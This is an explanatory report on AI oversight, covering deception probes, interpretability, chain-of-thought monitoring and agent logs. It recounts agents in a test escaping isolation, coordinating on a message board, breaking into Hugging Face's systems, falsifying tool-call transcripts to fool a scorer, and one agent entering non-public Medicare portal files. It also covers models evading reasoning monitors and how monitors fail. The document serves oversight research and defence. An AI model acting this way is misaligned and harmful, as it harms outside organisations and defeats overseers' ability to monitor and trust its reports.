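von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception. They collected 8,916 responses from three open models, which answered factual questions either as a helpful assistant or in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said in its ordinary role.

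Each probe's score was its AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false answer above every true one scores 0.

In the first test, the false answers followed an instruction to play a role and the true ones did not, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The second test removed that clue by placing both answers after the same role-play instruction. A separate test set truth against obedience. The model had to answer a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right one. These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the three models:

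| How researchers trained the probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Asking the model "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
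| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All four older probes in the table look useful in the first column, but two of them do worse than guessing in the second. In the last column, they usually rate the wrong answer as more truthful. Every older probe failed at least one of the researchers' tests.

Von Klinski and colleagues chose a definition of deception that includes falsehoods told in requested role-play, because a user who reads a falsehood is exposed to it whatever the reason behind it. One could object that a deception detector should ignore such role-play. This objection has some force against the role-play results, but it doesn't explain why a probe would score "[11]" higher than "(13)".

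The new probe did better because its training data included questions where the instruction demanded the wrong answer, which separated truth from obedience. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 on role-play answers is better evidence, because it was not trained on them. Other misleading clues probably remain to be found. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on role-play answers with the same instruction. The experiments covered only single exchanges, not long conversations.

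*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that deception probes scoring above 0.96 on clean test sets became unreliable when the text changed. After training on more varied writing styles, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. Kumar similarly concludes that the weakness came from narrow training data, not from a basic limit of linear probes.

If lies are rare, most alarms from even a probe that scores 0.976 would be false, as with alarms for rare plant faults. As a rough estimate, if the probe's scores for true and false answers follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90 percent of false answers would also flag about 6.5 percent of true ones. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, only about one alarm in 73 would be real. Reviewers could still use the probe to choose which transcripts to read first, but a single alarm would not justify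 shutting down an agent.

### Screening and assurance

Amodei begins his case for interpretability with the possibility that training might give models a tendency to deceive that nobody intended. Overseers can't reliably detect this from what a model says and does, so they need to look inside it. He wants the equivalent of a brain scan, which would probably reveal many kinds of problems, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. In 2025 he strongly expected such a scan to exist within five to ten years, but he thought extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore called for more researchers, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and chip export controls to allow more time for interpretability to develop. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

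His evidence included an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that the tools can help investigators, but it doesn't show that they would reveal a flaw no one had been told to look for.

According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, now considers the most ambitious version of interpretability probably dead because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what models are thinking. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to methods it could test on practical safety tasks. He pointed out that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's research on signs of testing in a Claude Sonnet model. *A Pragmatic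 Vision for Interpretability*, from the same team, advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as probes or reading a model's written reasoning, and add complexity only when those fail.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and said that overseers needed a portfolio of methods. The lie-detector results are consistent with his favorable view of probes, since a probe with better training data passed the tests that the others failed. They also support using several methods, because a misleading clue that causes errors in a probe may not affect a different kind of check.

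Amodei and Nanda both expect partial understanding to be useful, but they disagree about whether a clean result could ever justify trusting a powerful model. As with a silent alarm, the answer depends on what share of problems the scan would catch. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden dangerous aim and the scan gives no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the chance that a given model has such an aim from 10 percent to about 4 percent if the scan detects 60 percent of them, and to about 0.1 percent if it detects 99 percent. The 60 percent scan is well worth running as a screen, but only the 99 percent scan comes close to assurance.

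So far the evidence favours Nanda's more modest view. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Amodei's company recommended the lens for flagging transcripts but declined to call it sufficient for monitoring. They warned that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the lens directions, as the line-breaking did, and that a plan might depend on a concept with no single-token name. No one has a detection rate for a real model to use in the calculation, because researchers can measure one only on flaws they planted or had already found, and those may be easier to detect than flaws that arise unnoticed in training.

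## Can overseers rely on an AI model's written reasoning?

A model's chain of thought is usually in ordinary language, so a person can read it without a probe or a lens. A developer can also have a second program, called a monitor, read all of it and flag suspicious passages. The developer can then block the model's action, substitute a safer one or ask a person to review it. This helps only if the text reveals something about the model's state.

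### Why the text can reveal the state

The main argument for relying on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results move only from earlier layers to later ones, so to use a late layer's result in another round of calculation, the model has to write a token, which then goes back in at the first layer. The chain of thought therefore serves as the model's working memory.

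Suppose a model has 80 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation. If it has to answer immediately, it can't complete a calculation of more than 80 steps in which each step depends on the one before. A longer question doesn't raise this limit, because the extra tokens go through the same 80 layers in parallel. To complete 400 such steps, the model has to write down intermediate results at least four times. Real models have a similar limit, although their layers don't match steps this neatly.

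Korbak and colleagues claim that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks. This follows from the architecture. They also claim that people can, by default, understand what the model writes there. That is an observation about current models, which learned to write from human text, and nothing in the architecture prevents a model from using words with meanings that differ from ordinary human usage.

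Models also write out reasoning when a task doesn't require it. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in the scoring of their training tasks. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud and consider it less dependable than a necessity to do so. A penalty on long reasoning, or a model's awareness that someone is reading, might remove it. The researchers could not tell how much of monitoring's success so far came from necessity and how much from propensity.

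The case for relying on necessity also requires that models keep reasoning in natural language and that the most dangerous acts need long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think the second condition probably holds for acts that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage. It may not hold for an agent that already has permission to delete a database, since deleting it takes one command. Even on a hard task, the model might not write down the part of its reasoning that would alarm an overseer.

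### Why the text can mislead

A model that can finish a task in one pass may write nothing useful about it. Korbak and colleagues say that monitoring can still catch some misbehaviour on such tasks, but they warn that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety.

A model's written reasoning may also fail to match the process that produced its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't reflect that computation. The exact wording may also carry information that a reader cannot see. Each failure needs its own test. Researchers can plant a cue to see whether the text mentions it, alter the text to see whether the answer changes, or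 paraphrase the text to see whether performance drops.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models by adding a hint to a question, comparing the answers with and without it, and checking whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), these and earlier tests showed that a hint can change a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. The models in those tests are now several generations old. Anthropic's recent system cards still report some unfaithful reasoning, though Davies and Bearman note that the results are improving in the company's more powerful models.

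Monitoring doesn't require written reasoning to be completely faithful. If a model writes that it will fake a test result but leaves out everything else that led to the decision, the text is a poor explanation, yet a monitor can still detect the plan. For this reason, researchers now often measure monitorability directly.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI published a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which it describes in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). They are of three types:

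- An intervention test changes something in the model's environment and asks whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour. For example, researchers ask a question with and without a hint, and the monitor has to detect from the reasoning that the hint influenced the answer.
- A process test uses a task with few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
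- An outcome-property test concerns behaviour that researchers can check independently. For example, they set a programming task that the model cannot complete honestly, and the monitor has to predict from the reasoning whether the model cheated.

OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean². In its simplest form, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, it is

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

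Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. Multiplying the two gives g-mean². A monitor that flags 80 percent of cheating runs and does not flag 90 percent of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Simple accuracy would be misleading here because, if the model cheats in 5 runs out of 100, a monitor that never flags anything is 95 percent accurate, but its g-mean² is 0.

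Intervention tests need a correction, because a model may give the hinted answer without having used the hint. Suppose it gives that answer in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 50 of 100 with it. The hint then accounts for at least 30 of the 50. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 24 of the 50, OpenAI's method credits it with catching 24 out of 30:

sensitivity = (24/50) ÷ (30/50) = 0.8

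The most favourable reading, 80 percent, assumes that every flag falls on an answer the hint caused. In the least favourable reading, which Fu and colleagues worked out, 20 of the flags fall on answers the model would have given anyway, which leaves 4 out of 30, or 13 percent. The monitor's real ability to catch the hint's effect could lie anywhere between these two figures. Melody Guan, the suite's lead author, and her colleagues published equivalent bounds in October 2026.

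Chance can also inflate the score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies OpenAI's public tests to another model, describes a safeguard against this. The evaluators sampled 30 responses with each intervention and 30 without it, then used some responses to choose the problems on which the intervention seemed to work and others to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would have favoured problems on which the intervention had seemed to work only by luck.

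A high score doesn't settle whether a monitor is good enough. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the model can easily try again whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Even a monitor with few false alarms can fail against a model that is trying to evade it.

### What the first results showed

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models of 2025 were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, did not meaningfully reduce monitorability in the two large training runs OpenAI examined, though OpenAI acknowledged that much larger runs might.

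More capable monitors did better, and more time to think helped a monitor more when it could see the model's reasoning. Asking the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped. Most of that benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying to the follow-up, not from the reply itself. An overseer who reads only the replies would therefore miss part of what the questions could reveal.

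Monitorability is weaker in some areas than these averages suggest. It was very low in one test, which looked for reasoning about pleasing the user. Each test also covers only one kind of behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

### Can models control what they write?

A monitor is less useful if the model can shape the text the monitor reads. OpenAI tested this ability in a study it reported in March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combined a standard test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. Thirteen models followed the instruction between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it.

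Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined as models reasoned for longer. In one open model, it fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased control slightly. OpenAI found the low scores reassuring but did not know why they were low or whether they would stay low.

The study measured writing in lowercase, which is only a proxy for concealing a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares 12 models and finds that the relationship between control and monitorability depends on the kind of instruction and the monitoring test. A rise in control is therefore a warning sign, but doesn't by itself show that monitors have stopped working.

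### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

The reassurance lasted about six months. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the new model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details. Longer texts are harder to control, so OpenAI compared texts of similar length. Among those between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the models followed the instruction about their reasoning this often:

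| Model | Texts that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

On the monitorability suite, most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, the gap between Astra and Sol largely closed in several tests, but not in two others. One of those two tests checks whether a patient's opinion influences the answer to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

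Astra's final answers in that test mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, which gave a monitor with access only to the answers more evidence. Across the suite, monitors given only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol, while monitors given everything generally did worse. OpenAI attributed part of the gain to flaws in the tests.

Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning may matter more in the long run. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, it could do far more than earlier models, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that the tasks it could manage this way might be about ten times longer than before, measured by how long a person would need. The argument from working memory still holds, but it applies to fewer tasks.

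Astra sometimes evaded monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task required, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little or no reasoning. The working-memory argument predicts this pattern.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model to be better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But a monitor produced those counts, and a less monitorable model could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 40 percent of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra. OpenAI's evaluations suggest that monitors can usually recognise highly destructive acts from the actions alone, so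 the comparison is more credible for those acts than for subtle ones, such as deliberately poor work.

### Disputed causes and later models

OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not significantly trained Astra's reasoning text directly, and quite confident that architecture changes did not explain the model's greater control over the text. News reports had claimed that Astra used a "looped" design, which repeats some layers and so allows more calculation before the model writes anything. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the model uses only a little of this, and OpenAI believes the damage so far is minimal.

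The reports led to a public argument, and TNW (2026) noted that people on both sides had written the 2025 position paper together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he wanted to "prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Bensinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Pachocki has also called it "very valid" to worry about models evading or disabling their monitors.

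OpenAI later studied its models from GPT-5 to Astra. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI attributed the loss of visibility to growing ability, architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation. This is compatible with OpenAI's earlier statement, which was about the model's control over its text, not how much it needs to write. In some trials, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

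Other developers have reported smaller changes. Davies and Bearman record that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier Mythos model. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models but still legible, with no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal length. GPT-6 Astra may therefore be an extreme case. But Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

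### Keeping the reasoning informative

Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative without correcting the behaviour. The usual recommendation is therefore to reward a model for its answers and actions and to hide the reasoning from the grader. OpenAI has committed not to directly train the reasoning of its leading models.

Korbak and colleagues note that training a model's answers to look good may also affect its written reasoning, even if developers don't train the reasoning directly, because the same weights usually produce both. People who rate the answers may see the reasoning and be influenced by it. A developer might use a monitor that reads the reasoning to find and fix flaws in its training tasks. Over many training runs, this could favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

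In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommended norms to address these concerns in its *Issue Brief*. It asks developers to publish monitorability evaluations and to let the results influence their choice of algorithms, data and architectures. It also recommends that, other things being equal, developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice" and, until interpretability offers similar insight, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long calculations.

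The Forum also declined to recommend that companies publish the reasoning, because publicity would put pressure on them to clean it up. Korbak and colleagues saw the same danger but made no recommendation either way. If they are right, publishing the reasoning could make it less useful to overseers. Giving a few qualified outsiders access instead avoids part of this problem.

A workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026 proposed such access, together with four indicators for companies to disclose. Davies wrote this first version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* with Oliver Guest. The later version with Bearman describes the indicators more exactly:

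| Indicator | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Results on tests for each of the three mismatches between text and process |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone |

If a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful acts from the actions alone and 85 when it also reads the reasoning, access to the reasoning raises the detection rate by 25 percentage points. If that gain shrinks, either the reasoning has become less informative or the monitoring of actions has improved, and in both cases protecting the reasoning is worth less effort.

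After Astra's release, Davies and Bearman made outside access a fifth indicator and extended it to relevant details of the architecture, because a model can keep writing reasoning it no longer needs. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each fully disclosed uplift but only partly disclosed the other four indicators. Outsiders cannot easily compare the companies' figures because each company uses different tests. Most results also come from private evaluations that nobody else can repeat.

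Fu and colleagues tried to improve the reasoning itself by training models to describe how hints, extra evidence or pressure in the prompt had affected them. Monitorability scores generally rose. On one task, however, the score rose by 12.45 points under the favourable reading but fell by 6.22 under the unfavourable one, so it's unclear whether monitors caught more of the hint's real effects. The method also trains the reasoning text directly, which the Forum would prefer developers to avoid. A model might learn to report the kinds of influence covered in training and omit others.

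### The cost, and the risk of losing it

OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation and slightly lower ability the "monitorability tax". Suppose a large model uses 5 units of computation per token and writes 400 tokens, while a small one uses 1 unit per token and writes 3,000. The small model uses 3,000 units instead of 2,000, and the user may wait longer, but the monitor has seven and a half times as much text to read.

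A company that is alone in accepting this tax may lose business to one that doesn't. Davies and Bearman hope that shared disclosure would reassure each developer that its competitors were accepting it too. But they admit that the scrutiny Astra attracted did not stop OpenAI from releasing it, so concern for reputation may not be enough.

Protecting the reasoning could also hinder other safety work. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that training a model's reasoning steps directly could make it considerably safer. A firm rule against such training would prevent any such gain. The Forum accepts this and says it may have to relax its norms if the benefit proves larger than the loss of monitorability.

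A more basic objection is that written reasoning may soon stop being useful to overseers. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that if growing ability alone explains the decline in monitorability, reasoning monitors are unlikely to remain useful for another year without active improvement. This is one commentator's forecast, and the commentator suspects that something else contributed to the decline. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has no plan to reverse the trend, but OpenAI says it is looking for ways to do so and investigating alternatives, including monitors that read activations. It has also said it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models behave well outside training, but it left the details for later.

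The loss would matter less to a developer that used the reasoning only to catch misbehaviour and never to clear a model of suspicion. A safety argument that depends on monitoring is more vulnerable, because a score for one model is little guide to the next. Davies and Bearman want new measurements every quarter or with every release, and a developer would also need another safeguard ready in case the results were poor.

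## What do records of AI agents' actions show, and how soon?

When a model writes down less of its reasoning, overseers can still look at what it does. An agent's software tools can record each call it makes to them. Suppose the invoice agent described earlier pays a supplier £4,000. The payment could leave five kinds of record:

| Record | In this example | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The instruction to pay, and the tool's reply | Whether the money arrived |
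| Network traffic | A connection to the bank at 14:02 | The content, if encrypted |
| Files changed | A new line in the accounts | Files the agent only read |
| Messages between agents | A purchasing agent's request to pay | Messages on channels nobody records |
| Identity | The account that made the payment | Which agent it was, if several share the account |

These records come from different machines, so an overseer can compare them. The tool call is a command, like the signal to close a valve, while the bank's own statement is closer to a reading of the valve's position.

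Chan, Ezell and colleagues made an early case for collecting such records in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They discussed three measures: identifiers, which let a website or bank recognize an AI agent and can indicate whose it is; real-time monitoring, which flags problems while the agent is working; and activity logs, which let people reconstruct events later.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls for each action's record to include the evidence the agent used, any signs of uncertainty and the rule that permitted the action. It also calls for overseers to judge whole runs. If the invoice agent may send up to £10,000 at a time, ten payments of £9,000 to one supplier would each pass a check on single payments. The paper is a perspective piece and does not test whether such records prevent accidents.

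By mid-2026 OpenAI had adopted these measures unevenly. It kept detailed logs of its agents' runs, but many of its research agents shared one credential for a service that supplied software packages, so OpenAI could not tell from the credential which agent was using it. Its monitoring of agents' written reasoning had also concentrated on internal coding work rather than research runs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

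In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal service, which becomes a message board |
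| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the test and the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders find that agents have taken over the service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
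| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | A further alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably involved and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own agents. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. It made the connection three days later, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the breach.

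Agent identifiers might not have helped Hugging Face. The agents were using its real users' credentials, so its records would have pointed to those users. An identifier works only if the agent presents it, and an agent using someone else's account can leave it out.

On 27 June, OpenAI staff received an alert, traced it to the right test and found the message board, but let the run continue. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Under the five conditions, the signal tracked the state and people noticed it, but they did not understand how serious it was, and the signal did not reach everyone who needed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early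 signals could have led to an earlier response.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI then reviewed its past runs and found an earlier breach. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending had accessed non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI had a record of the run, but it did not recognise the breach until August. The agency that ran the portal, Services Australia, had not detected it either. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an investigation would ask why. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Its dates divide the delay into four parts:

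| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| Services Australia sees the email | 10 to 11 September | about 1.5 days |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | about 4 days |

The Tom's Hardware article *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the date in the United States. By Australian dates, OpenAI took 83 days.

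The email went to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. Checking it hourly would have saved little more than a day out of about 88. Recognising the breach sooner, or reporting it promptly, could have saved weeks. Until the portal went offline, anyone else who found the same weakness might have used it.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. None appeared to mention Medicare. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting other organisations go on a slower track for security reasons. Announcing a weakness before its owner has fixed it could help attackers, which is a good reason to delay publication but does not justify delaying a private warning to the owner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

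### The time it takes to read the records

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

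If a person spent ten seconds on each item, reading them all would take

70,000 × 10 seconds = 700,000 seconds ≈ 194 hours

That is more than 24 eight-hour days for one person. To keep up as the messages arrived, OpenAI would have needed about five people, each reading eight hours a day without a break.

Ten seconds is optimistic, because many messages made little sense without their context. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned it was part of a name an agent had chosen for itself.

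Someone also had to find the messages in a store of about 20 million files and folders, which would take one person nearly 28 working years to skim at the same rate. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long. If each had two million tokens, they would contain roughly two billion words, which would take one person more than 60 years to read full-time at 250 words a minute.

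Software therefore has to do most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and estimate that the work took about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. They say they could not otherwise have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

Software can also read records soon enough for someone to intervene. On 11 July, about eleven and a half hours passed between the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data and the first command that agents ran on its servers. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

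OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate after it knew what to look for. A faster alert also would not have changed the decision on 27 June, when staff had the information and judged that the run could continue. The new rule to pause when in doubt addresses that decision more directly.

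### Checking the monitors

An automated reader can fail silently, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did in 2003. One of the investigators' AI agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

A chart with missing data can look as complete as a correct one, so it helps to compare totals. If the tools recorded 10,000 calls and the monitor processed 9,200, someone needs to find the other 800. Another check is to sample, as Wijk and colleagues did when they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. Even if they had found the action behind every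 sampled message, the actions behind up to 3 percent of all messages could still have been missing, at a 95 percent confidence level.

Neither check shows whether the monitor interpreted the records correctly. To test this, a developer can plant harmless examples of bad behaviour, just as engineers test an alarm with artificial faults. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes to test whether its controls work. But as with flaws planted in models, a monitor that catches every planted example may still miss a new kind of misbehaviour.

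A monitor may also share the faults of the agents whose transcripts it reads. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. Its summary of one incident did not make clear that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The researchers did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A shared fault would be easier to spot if a different company's model also read the transcripts and people read a random sample.

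### Records that the agents altered

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, so the transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. The cases they found were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the test's automated scorer, not people, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

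In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two reports may refer to different logs. Still, the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators contained false entries, so an overseer should not rely on a transcript alone.

A second record, kept on a machine the agent cannot change, would help. If an agent's transcript shows no connection to an outside website but the network log shows one, the mismatch is a warning even before anyone knows which record is wrong.

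### Acts and aims

Even a complete, accurate log of an agent's actions may not show why the agent took them. OpenAI concluded that its agents broke into Hugging Face to find solutions to their test, an explanation Fortune (2026) had reported in July. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many agents were already confident, correctly, that their tasks were impossible to complete as intended.

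The difference affects what a developer should fix. Hiding the solutions more securely would do little to stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer. Removing impossible tasks would give agents less reason to cheat in both cases.

The investigators' explanation has better support because they could connect messages on the board to the reasoning of the agents that wrote and read them. A log of network traffic would not have allowed this. But the investigators relied on written reasoning, which can misrepresent how an agent reached a decision, and on AI summaries that they could not fully check.

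### Who can keep the records, and who can see them

Detailed logs can harm the people and organisations they describe. A full record of the invoice agent's work would include suppliers' bank details. The agents' message board contained working credentials for Hugging Face's systems, so anyone who copied the board could have used the credentials until Hugging Face replaced them. Kasneci and Kasneci cite research in which attackers extracted private information from agents' stored memory.

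A company can reduce these risks by removing secrets from its logs, limiting who can read them and deleting them after a set period, but each precaution may also remove evidence. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach up to 54 days after it happened. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it might never have found the breach.

Outside investigators can see only what the developer lets them see. OpenAI at first invited Wijk and colleagues for two days. By their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. They say the return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report.

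OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, so the investigators did not check its account of the June alert. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

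Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the computing credits. They acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings. Air accident investigators face less of this problem because the law gives them access to the flight recorders.

METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI was the narrower kind, and its report came out 44 days after the attack ended.

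## How transparent must an AI system be for human oversight to work?

The information people need to oversee an AI system depends on the decision they face and how long they have to make it. A report that comes out weeks after an attack can still help a developer change how it trains its agents, but a radiologist deciding whether a patient is bleeding into the brain may have only minutes.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for planning oversight. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present doesn't count as success on its own. They also ask separately whether a workable intervention exists, but their preconditions otherwise closely match the five conditions for preventing harm.

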